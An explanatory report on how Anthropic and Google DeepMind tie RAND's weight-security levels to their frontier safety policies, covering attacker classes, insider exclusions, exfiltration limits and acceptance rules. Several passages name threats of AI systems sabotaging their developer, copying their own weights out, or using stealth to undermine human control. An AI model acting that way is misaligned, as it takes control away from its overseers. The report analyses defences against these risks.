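# How AI developers use RAND's security levels in their frontier safety policies

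## What are RAND's security levels, and how can a safety policy use them?

RAND's security levels are five grades of protection against the theft of an AI model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues (RAND, May 2024), defines each level by the strongest class of attacker it should be able to stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models. Some of these policies refer to RAND's levels, but how much a reference commits the developer to can range from nothing to a great deal.

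### Why stolen weights matter

A developer that offers a model over the internet keeps the weights on servers it controls and sends customers only the model's answers. The developer can therefore add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and staff who watch for misuse. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other hardware without the filters or monitoring, and can train it further until it stops refusing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report on protecting research know-how, describes a stolen weight file as an "immediate, deployable capability", because the thief can run and retrain the model without doing any research.

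The thief also avoids most of the cost of developing a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, an attacker needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Nobody can undo a leak, either. By early 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

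Weights are easier to guard than a model's other ingredients, such as its architecture, which an engineer can memorize. The weights of a frontier model (one at or beyond the most advanced of its time) take up terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read them. None of this applies when developers publish the weights, because anyone can then download them.

### The five levels

To build the scale, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, money, time and access behind an operation. Each security level corresponds to the class with the same number.

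| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
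| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure built up over decades |

A system can meet RAND's definition of a security level and still be breached. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations (OC4) by the leading institutions, and SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can thwart most of their top-priority operations. The most capable states can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. When scoring methods of attack, RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds, so even a developer at SL4 could lose its weights to a state that keeps trying.

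OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher. The researcher has little of a syndicate's money or hacking skill, but may already have access to the weights. Nevo and colleagues group the two because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. Their list of SL3 measures therefore covers both. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that promises to protect against criminal hackers but not against its own employees has therefore promised only part of SL3.

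### Goals and benchmarks

Each level has a security goal and a security benchmark. The goal is to stop a particular kind of attacker. The benchmark is a list of concrete measures that RAND and its experts judge to be roughly the minimum needed to reach that goal.

To compile the lists, RAND identified 38 methods of attack and rated how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Defences against a method normally start at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so the defences against it start at SL3. Side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a machine's stray electromagnetic emissions, score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, and protection against the simplest of them starts at SL4. RAND then revised the lists over several rounds of expert comment, so the benchmarks also reflect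 a good deal of judgement that isn't in the scores.

RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Meeting all but one item in a benchmark may not be enough, because a thief needs only one way in. For example, strong protection of the main copy of the weights does not help if a less secure copy has been forgotten on another server.

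One SL3 measure, which RAND calls "permitted interfaces", shows how a goal and a benchmark can come apart. SL3 has to stop an employee with a legitimate reason to work with the weights from leaving with a copy. The benchmark answers this by denying everyone direct read access: even authorised staff may reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND then offers three ways of doing it:

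- The security team approves a small set of functions that are hard to abuse, for instance one that accepts text and returns only the model's output.
- Researchers run whatever code they like on a secure server, but the server limits how much data can leave it, for example to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year.
- Researchers work without such limits on a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room where security staff keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

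A security team may decide that some of these measures are too weak, or add others. The experts argued heatedly over limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. A developer could reject the output limit and still pursue the SL3 goal with other measures.

The numbers in the second option are also a poor basis for a specification. They are examples, and a developer who copied them into a policy could end up with a rule that fails to protect the weights. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might receive 1 GB of output a month, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher could extract 1.2 per cent of a one-terabyte model's weights in a year, and fifty working together could extract 60 per cent, far above the 1 per cent given in the same passage. RAND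 advises a large safety margin, since a compressed copy or a fraction of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities.

A developer can therefore promise to meet either the goal or the benchmark. Promising to meet the goal lets engineers pick the best measures for their own systems, but gives outsiders no checklist to inspect. The benchmark provides one, though a developer could implement every measure on it and still have its model weights stolen. Google DeepMind refers to the goals.

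Promises about goals are also harder to judge at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some believed the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, though these would have limited connectivity and fixed software. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes the level's name from the 2024 report and is a first attempt at a formal standard, which RAND had said its benchmarks were not. A compliance regime needs more than a standard.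 In a separate study of sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND identifies four necessary elements: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The benchmarks could supply material for the security requirements, but the other three elements would have to come from elsewhere.

### The if-then logic of a safety policy

Whether a model needs SL2 or SL4 depends on what it can do, how much harm that could cause and whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. The levels themselves do not determine this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat their own extension of the framework as a description of what an organisation would probably need to do if it wanted to keep something from an attacker of a given strength. They rename the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from new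 levels for research know-how.

Developers address that question in frontier safety policies, their published rules on which model capabilities call for which protections. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper lists twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025. Eleven of the policies covered the security of model weights, and nine used capability thresholds.

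A policy with thresholds is a series of if-then rules. The developer first considers how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a beginner make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, which is the ability a model would need to do this, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply specified protections. Some cover deployment, such as blocking dangerous requests, and others secure the model's weights. If the protections are not ready, the developer may have to hold the model back. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the policies and for halting development in eight.

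Requirements can also differ in timing. Under the second version of OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards against misuse before release, but it needs suitable security controls during development, because a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model.

RAND's scale is useful in the "then" half of such a rule. In its first framework, which METR quotes in an earlier edition of its comparison, OpenAI promised security "appropriately tailored" to models with a high or critical level of risk. A reader cannot tell from this whether OpenAI meant to stop a lone hacker or an intelligence agency. A term such as "SL3" or "OC4" would make that clear.

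Three policies matter most for the use of RAND's levels:

- Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It pairs capability thresholds with the safeguards that each one requires.
- OpenAI published the trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It grades models by the severity of the risk they pose in several fields, among them biological weapons and cyberattacks.
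- Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds go by the name of Critical Capability Levels.

Anthropic's policy preceded RAND's final report by eight months, though RAND had issued an interim report in 2023. RAND observed that existing policies often already defined their own security levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but had not yet set out concrete security measures. It offered its report as a rough blueprint for those measures. The companies also contributed to the report, since their employees made up almost half of the experts interviewed.

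### Four ways to use a level

When a developer mentions a RAND level in a policy, the mention can do one of four quite different jobs.

- The developer can commit to the level. It states that once a model reaches a certain threshold, the model's weights will have protection at, say, SL3. Outsiders can then ask whether the developer has kept its word, and a shortfall counts as a breach.
- It can recommend the level to the whole industry without promising to meet it alone. There is an argument for this: if a rival leaves an equally capable model poorly guarded, thieves can go there instead, and one company's expensive precautions buy the public little safety. But a developer that only recommends SL4 breaks no promise by staying at SL2.
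- It can borrow the goal under another name, by describing attackers much as RAND does and giving the resulting standard a title of its own. This can bind the developer as firmly as an open commitment to the RAND level. The reader has to compare the definitions closely, though, because a small exception (for insiders, say) can lower the real level of protection.
- It can cite the level as background, for instance by listing RAND's report among the sources its security team consulted. That may tell the reader something about how the team thinks, but it creates no duty to reach any level.

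A developer can use the same document to commit to one security level for its current models and recommend a higher level for more dangerous future models.

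## How did Anthropic's security standard draw on RAND's levels?

Anthropic's use of RAND's work has changed with each major version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 the company promised a list of security measures that would follow RAND's report. In 2024 it adopted its own standard, defined mainly by the attackers it should stop. Since February 2026 it has recommended SL4 to the whole industry for two kinds of dangerous model, but it has not promised to reach SL4 unilaterally.

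### The missing list

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 is a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass harm. Version 1.0 of the policy, from September 2023, listed some ASL-3 security measures and said Anthropic would publish a fuller list once RAND's report was out. RAND published the report in May 2024. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, complained that the fuller list never appeared.

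The closest substitute is Anthropic's October 2024 description of 17 types of security control that it planned for ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) still keeps this description on its web page for the policy. Several of the controls resemble RAND's measures for SL3. Researchers would use tools that give them no direct access to the weights, and nobody would have permanent, high-privilege access. Employees who needed access would have to give a reason and get approval. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders. It called the descriptions "non-binding", so it could drop any of these measures without breaking its policy, and it kept them general to avoid helping attackers.

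In version 2.0, which took effect the same day, Anthropic replaced the specific controls with outcomes its security had to achieve. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding of the risks improved. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the update a step backwards. It argued that without concrete measures, outsiders have little to verify and must trust Anthropic to handle the risks well.

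RAND warns that its benchmarks are not a complete standard, which gives some support to Anthropic's outcome-based approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) keeps that approach. To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, the company must analyse the threats, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits and cover any partner's systems that run its models. The policy lists the kinds of control Anthropic expects to need but gives few figures, apart from an estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would need to work on security or closely related tasks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether Anthropic has met the standard.

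In that version, Anthropic cites RAND's report only in a list of existing guidance with which it will align "where appropriate", alongside publications by government agencies and standards bodies. This does not commit Anthropic to reaching any RAND level. The standard resembles RAND's levels in that Anthropic defines ASL-3 by the attackers it should stop.

### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

Under version 2.2, ASL-3 should leave Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. Anthropic puts these groups in scope:

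- hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups;
- terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams;
- employees, but only those who pose what Anthropic calls "basic insider risk";
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance by recruiting an employee or devising a new kind of attack. It also does not cover about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks on previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic reasons that a model at this threshold should not add much to what such groups can already do, and it requires further testing to confirm this.

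Anthropic does not translate these groups into RAND's attacker classes. The following table is an inference from the two sets of definitions.

| RAND's class | Does ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Yes |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | Yes |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Yes |
| OC3: insiders with significant access | No, only employees without access to the systems that process weights |
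| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | Mostly no, only untargeted state campaigns |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | No |

On this reading, ASL-3 falls short of SL3 because Anthropic excludes insiders with significant access, whom RAND includes in OC3. Anthropic also excludes targeted state operations, but this makes no difference because SL3 does not have to stop them either. Excluding the ten or so best-resourced non-state groups probably makes no difference either, since their means exceed RAND's rough limit for OC3.

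### The insider exclusion

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. "Sophisticated" here refers to access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither persistent nor temporary access, so an employee who could request access but hasn't yet done so seems to fit both definitions.

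Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. Anthropic describes the change to the insider rule as a "minor revision" to a footnote, but under version 2.2 it would have to delete the model's weights if it could achieve neither ASL-3 security nor an equally strong temporary arrangement. Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it first applied, though the timing does not prove that the company would have failed the earlier standard.

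In its changelog, Anthropic defends the exclusion separately for each threshold that called for ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it says the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considers this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a method of bypassing safeguards across many requests) than from theft of the model's weights, and adds that relatively few employees could steal them. For the other threshold, the ability to automate an entry-level AI researcher's work, it says the main danger is an AI system sabotaging its own developer, which generally doesn't require theft.

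The weapons argument holds for some thefts. If an employee secretly sold the weights to a major state, the buyer would probably have weapons experts already, and a model that helps beginners would add little. The argument fails if the employee posts the weights online, because large numbers of people could then use the model without safeguards. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, and version 2.2 requires it to do so promptly, but it cannot recall leaked weights. Even if jailbreaks are more likely, insider theft would be worth preventing unless it is very improbable or the precautions cost too much. Anthropic gives no figures for the probability or the cost in its changelog.

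Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised another problem with excluding sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. Outside attackers often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If many technical employees count as sophisticated insiders, he argued, Anthropic may struggle to protect itself from cybercrime groups, which ASL-3 does cover, unless it can also withstand those employees. He noted that outsiders do not know what share of the staff counts as sophisticated insiders. A hacker with a stolen password may fail where a trusted colleague would succeed, but the two threats overlap enough that the exclusion could weaken protection against attackers whom Anthropic still promises to stop.

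Anthropic's argument about automated research is stronger, because an AI system can sabotage its developer without stealing anything. But then it is unclear why Anthropic required ASL-3 security at that threshold. It may have done so partly because its security standards also guard against tampering with models.

### The controls in practice

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it reported more than 100 security controls. Under two-party authorisation, no employee can access the weights without a second person's approval. Staff computers run only software that Anthropic has approved, which makes it harder for an intruder to install malicious programs. These controls also hinder insiders, including those outside the standard's scope. A researcher who wants to steal the weights has to deceive or recruit a colleague, though Anthropic doesn't promise that the controls will stop that researcher.

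Anthropic also limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. With an invented file size of 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and an invented limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about 18.5 days to copy everything. At 1 gigabit per second, the same theft would take less than four and a half hours.

The delay helps only if someone notices the traffic. Over a year, a connection of 10 megabits per second could carry almost 20 copies of the model. RAND's example of a strict output limit, 1 per cent of the weights per year, would allow 20 gigabytes, or an average of about 5 kilobits per second. That is some 2,000 times slower than the hypothetical 10-megabit limit. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and expected to lower them until it would be very difficult for thieves to finish copying the model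 before being detected.

### SL4 becomes a recommendation

Version 2.2 promised stronger security for more dangerous models. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI development, Anthropic required at least an ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect the weights from "state-level adversaries". It expected models that could give substantial help to a state's weapons programme to need ASL-4 too. However, Anthropic never set out ASL-4 in detail.

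In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 appears only among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic has since revised both of the relevant thresholds, but as of version 3.4 SL4 remains a recommendation:

| Threshold | Recommendation for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: a model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers on the most worrying threats |
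| Automated research: AI can replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical AI development; alignment tests; stronger internal testing of safeguards; externally reviewed Risk Reports |

For novel weapons, Anthropic does not promise to increase weight security beyond ASL-3. For automated research, it promises to fund and complete "moonshot" security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers, but it could complete these without reaching SL4. Anthropic also plans to have AI search its development logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. This addresses part of the insider problem that ASL-3 left out, but it falls short of the recommended standard, under which even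 employees with maximum access could not use the company's systems to cause a catastrophe.

The recommendation for automated research also doesn't match Anthropic's stated aim. Anthropic says that theft should not make even teams backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. But SL4 covers only such states' standard operations, and a model that could transform AI research would be a top priority for them. Anthropic says that the necessary level depends on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, so SL4 might be enough if the leading states joined one. Otherwise, Anthropic's aim seems closer to SL5.

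Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic accepts further obligations:

- If it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and deployment if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
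- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. It will again delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

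"Highly capable" means a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, so a model that crosses only the novel-weapons threshold triggers neither obligation to delay. Those obligations also don't apply in a close race where at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is when Anthropic says a unilateral pause would do the least good. Anthropic says it may still choose to pause in other circumstances.

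### Does the difficulty of SL5 justify the change?

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that the safeguards for its higher levels might be impossible for a single company to implement. As an example, it cited RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible".

RAND's statement is weak support for declining to promise SL4, because it concerns a harder level. It is more relevant to the old policy, in which Anthropic expected that dramatic acceleration of AI research might call for something stronger than ASL-4. Even if that level of security were impossible, Anthropic could still keep an if-then promise, because a developer that cannot secure a model well enough can decline to train it. The main difficulty is stopping while competitors continue.

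Anthropic makes that argument too, for both SL4 and SL5. It says that if one careful company pauses, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The argument depends on two assumptions: that competitors would catch up quickly, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its poorly secured models would add. The second is especially uncertain for weight security, because if Anthropic had the most capable model in the world, a state that stole it would gain something no competitor could yet offer. Appendix A partly accounts for this by requiring more of Anthropic when it has a clear lead.

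*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously supports the new version. GovAI argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company will not follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a more critical view from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk.

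### Has Anthropic reached either threshold?

Anthropic has not declared the novel-weapons threshold crossed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion. In one exercise, expert teams used the model to produce reports on biological problems, and no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

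*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met on 10 November 2026, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, contains Anthropic's judgement that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

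Evidence from existing models put Anthropic close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Zinner writes that METR, which reviewed the unredacted evidence, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

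The declaration makes the SL4 recommendation relevant to Anthropic's own models, but does not oblige the company to follow it. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, it could be obliged to delay, as a clear leader would be, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

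Anthropic has nonetheless delayed its next frontier model, partly to improve weight security. At the end of November, Amodei announced that training would start in January instead of November. Mathur reports that Anthropic wanted time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised its own requirements for training the next generation of models. Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

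## How do Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum use the levels?

Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels more directly than Anthropic does. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a numbered security level for every threshold at which a model could contribute to severe harm, but Google can accept a model whose security falls short. OpenAI lists types of security control without tying them to a RAND level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, publishes guidance for developers.

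### From Google's own tiers to RAND's levels

Google used its own security tiers in its first framework (May 2024). It switched to levels matched with RAND's in version 2.0 (February 2025) and kept them in version 3.0 (September 2025). Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

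Versions 3.0 (2025) and 3.1 (2026) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* define "security level N" as protection "generally aligned" with RAND's SL of the same number. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its benchmarks, and quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks aren't a complete standard. It could therefore claim level 3 without limiting researchers' output or adopting any other specific measure on RAND's SL3 list. To check the claim, an outsider would have to judge whether Google's own measures could stop a cybercrime syndicate or a disloyal employee.

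Google also applies the levels to threats other than theft, the problem RAND addressed. In version 3.1, it says security should also prevent "unauthorized modification" of the weights, such as an attacker removing a model's safeguards. For its thresholds on AI research, Google wants security to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company's systems. It acknowledges that RAND's framework was not specifically designed for these thresholds, but calls it the most useful reference available. RAND's attacker classes describe human operations, so they are a poor fit for a model that tries to escape.

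### What level 2+ adds

Version 3.1 also raised the security level for misuse, meaning the use of a model to cause harm with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Earlier versions recommended SL2 for these thresholds, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI. The new recommendation is "Security Level 2+", which is Google's own invention. It starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google gives these examples:

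- teams dedicated to insider risk, with background checks and identity verification for staff who have sensitive access;
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs;
- exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced attackers;
- active searches for intruders, and staff ready to respond to incidents at any hour.

RAND's OC3 consists of insiders and well-resourced criminals, so level 2+ is aimed at roughly the same attackers as SL3. But RAND expects a system at SL3 to stop these attackers, while Google says only that the extra measures should "address risks" from them.

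Google says its own level 3 may include further measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and keep data from leaving, so 2+ may lack some of these. At 2+, a single employee might therefore be able to copy the weights without a colleague's approval. A background check might prevent such a person from being hired, and an insider risk team might notice the theft, but neither physically prevents the copying.

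Google says the additional measures "may include" those on its list, so it hasn't promised any particular one. Some may not be additional, because elsewhere in version 3.1 Google counts background checks among the "baseline controls" it considers sufficient against employees who misuse a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Which thresholds call for which level

Version 3.1 has five Critical Capability Levels:

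| Threshold | Recommended level | Google's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons: a model helps people with low to medium resources cause additional severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some of these threats are hard to defend against, so a leak could be highly damaging. But the people who would gain most probably can't mount a theft at the level of an OC3 group. |
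| Cyber: a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model. But automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, so stronger security is probably not worth the cost to innovation. |
| Manipulation (exploratory): a model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself. |
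| Accelerated AI research: developers have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially | 3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, with lasting consequences. But the acceleration would come from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less. |
| Automated AI research: a model can fully replace any Google team working to improve AI, at comparable cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous models. This could be catastrophic, so exceptional security is worth the cost if the whole field adopts it. |

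Like Anthropic's case for excluding insiders, the argument about weapons is weaker if the thief passes the weights on rather than using them to build a weapon. Google recognises that a leak would be highly damaging, and the extra measures in 2+ make one less likely. But the eventual users' limited hacking skills are not a good reason to stop short of SL3 when somebody else could steal the weights for them.

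Google accepts that a state might steal a model for use in cyberattacks. Its case for level 2+ depends instead on how quickly defenders can respond. An attacker could start using a stolen model immediately, while companies need time to find flaws in their software and install fixes. Defenders who already have an equally capable model may have a head start, but otherwise a theft could do a lot of damage before they catch up.

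Google's recommendation for automated research resembles Anthropic's call for SL4 across the industry, and has the same weakness against a state that makes the model its top priority. Its lower recommendation for accelerated research also rests on the idea that weights are only part of what makes AI research faster. This makes the weights less valuable to steal, but the reduction is smaller for a thief that already has good researchers and tools.

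### How Google decides that security is good enough

Google describes each recommended level as the minimum that the whole field should apply. It says that its own security may often exceed these levels, but that it may also adjust the levels. It also says they will have limited social benefit unless every developer follows them. A separate acceptance rule determines what Google itself must do before it goes ahead with a model.

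Suppose Google trains a model that turns out to cross the weapons threshold. The process in version 3.1 would go roughly as follows:

1. Before the model's first release outside the company, Google tests its dangerous capabilities. If the results reach an "alert threshold", set slightly below the weapons threshold, Google examines the risk more closely and prepares a response.
2. Once Google concludes that the model has crossed the weapons threshold, it develops and tests safeguards against misuse. It also writes a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal governance body must approve before release.
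3. Google checks the security of the weights. It can accept the model if the weights have level 2+ protection, if it judges some other level of security adequate, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google requires the safeguards in the second step only for external release, but the security condition also covers models that it is still developing or using internally. However, Google requires the full capability assessment only before the first external release, and can skip it for low-risk releases, such as those to a small group of trusted testers. A model could therefore be on Google's servers for some time before anyone formally establishes that it needs level 2+. Google says it also assesses models during development and may apply protections before they reach a threshold.

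The most important exception is in the third step, where Google can judge security below 2+ adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Google doesn't specify whose models count. If competitors' models do, Google could justify protecting a model at SL2 because a rival protects an equally dangerous one at that level.

The exception makes sense if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model. It is much harder to justify if the rival's model is merely easier to steal, because a second poorly protected model gives thieves another chance. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the rival has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year and Google has a 2 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model leaks is 11.8 per cent. If Google lowers its security to match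 the rival's, that chance rises to 19 per cent.

The exception could also lower standards over time. If several developers had the same rule, each could point to the others' security as a reason not to improve its own. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since developers rarely reveal enough about their security to allow comparison.

Version 3.1 is somewhat stricter than version 3.0 in one respect. In version 3.0, Google would accept a model "if, for example", it met the listed conditions, which left room for unlisted grounds. In version 3.1, Google removed "for example" from the start of the rule but kept the option of judging other security adequate.

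Google also gives less detail on how it will test security than on how it will test safeguards against misuse, and it describes the safety case largely in terms of those safeguards. For security, it promises penetration tests, which are attempts to break into its systems, and "other kinds of assessments". It doesn't say in the framework that an outside party will confirm that a model has reached level 2+.

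### What the GovAI researcher made of version 3.1

The GovAI researcher considered version 3.1 a meaningful improvement, and thought the stronger security especially valuable because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. The review's opening is too generous in saying that Google "commits to a higher security standard" for misuse, because Google only recommends level 2+ and allows itself to accept something else.

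The researcher also welcomed the new Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for "significant but not severe" harm. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google can't rule out them significantly undermining human control. These thresholds prompt earlier assessment and some mitigation, but neither has a recommended security level. Google decides case by case whether the protection is adequate.

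The researcher's main criticisms were about accountability and vague definitions:

- Google says it will involve external experts as needed, but not when it will do so, what information they will receive or what role they will play.
- The two weapons thresholds differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google doesn't explain the difference.
- It is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached the stealth threshold.
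- The section on governance doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

The last point matters for weight security because the acceptance rule leaves much to Google's judgement. A strict internal reviewer might require level 2+ for a model that another would approve with less. The researcher suggested that Google publish Risk Reports, as Anthropic does, and noted that Anthropic has promised to have its reports externally reviewed under certain conditions.

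### Which thresholds Gemini models have reached

Google published a long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a new frontier model, in October 2026. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's summary, which says that the company "cannot rule out" the model, without safeguards, "approaching" three thresholds:

- the Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks;
- the Critical Capability Level for weapons, because of the biological information it could provide;
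- the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness.

This is weaker than saying that Argon has crossed them. The difference affects security because the acceptance rule applies once Google's assessment indicates that a model has reached a threshold. If Google treats Argon as having reached the first two thresholds, Argon's recommended level is 2+. The stealth threshold has no recommended level. Google says it has introduced new mitigations in response to Argon's capabilities.

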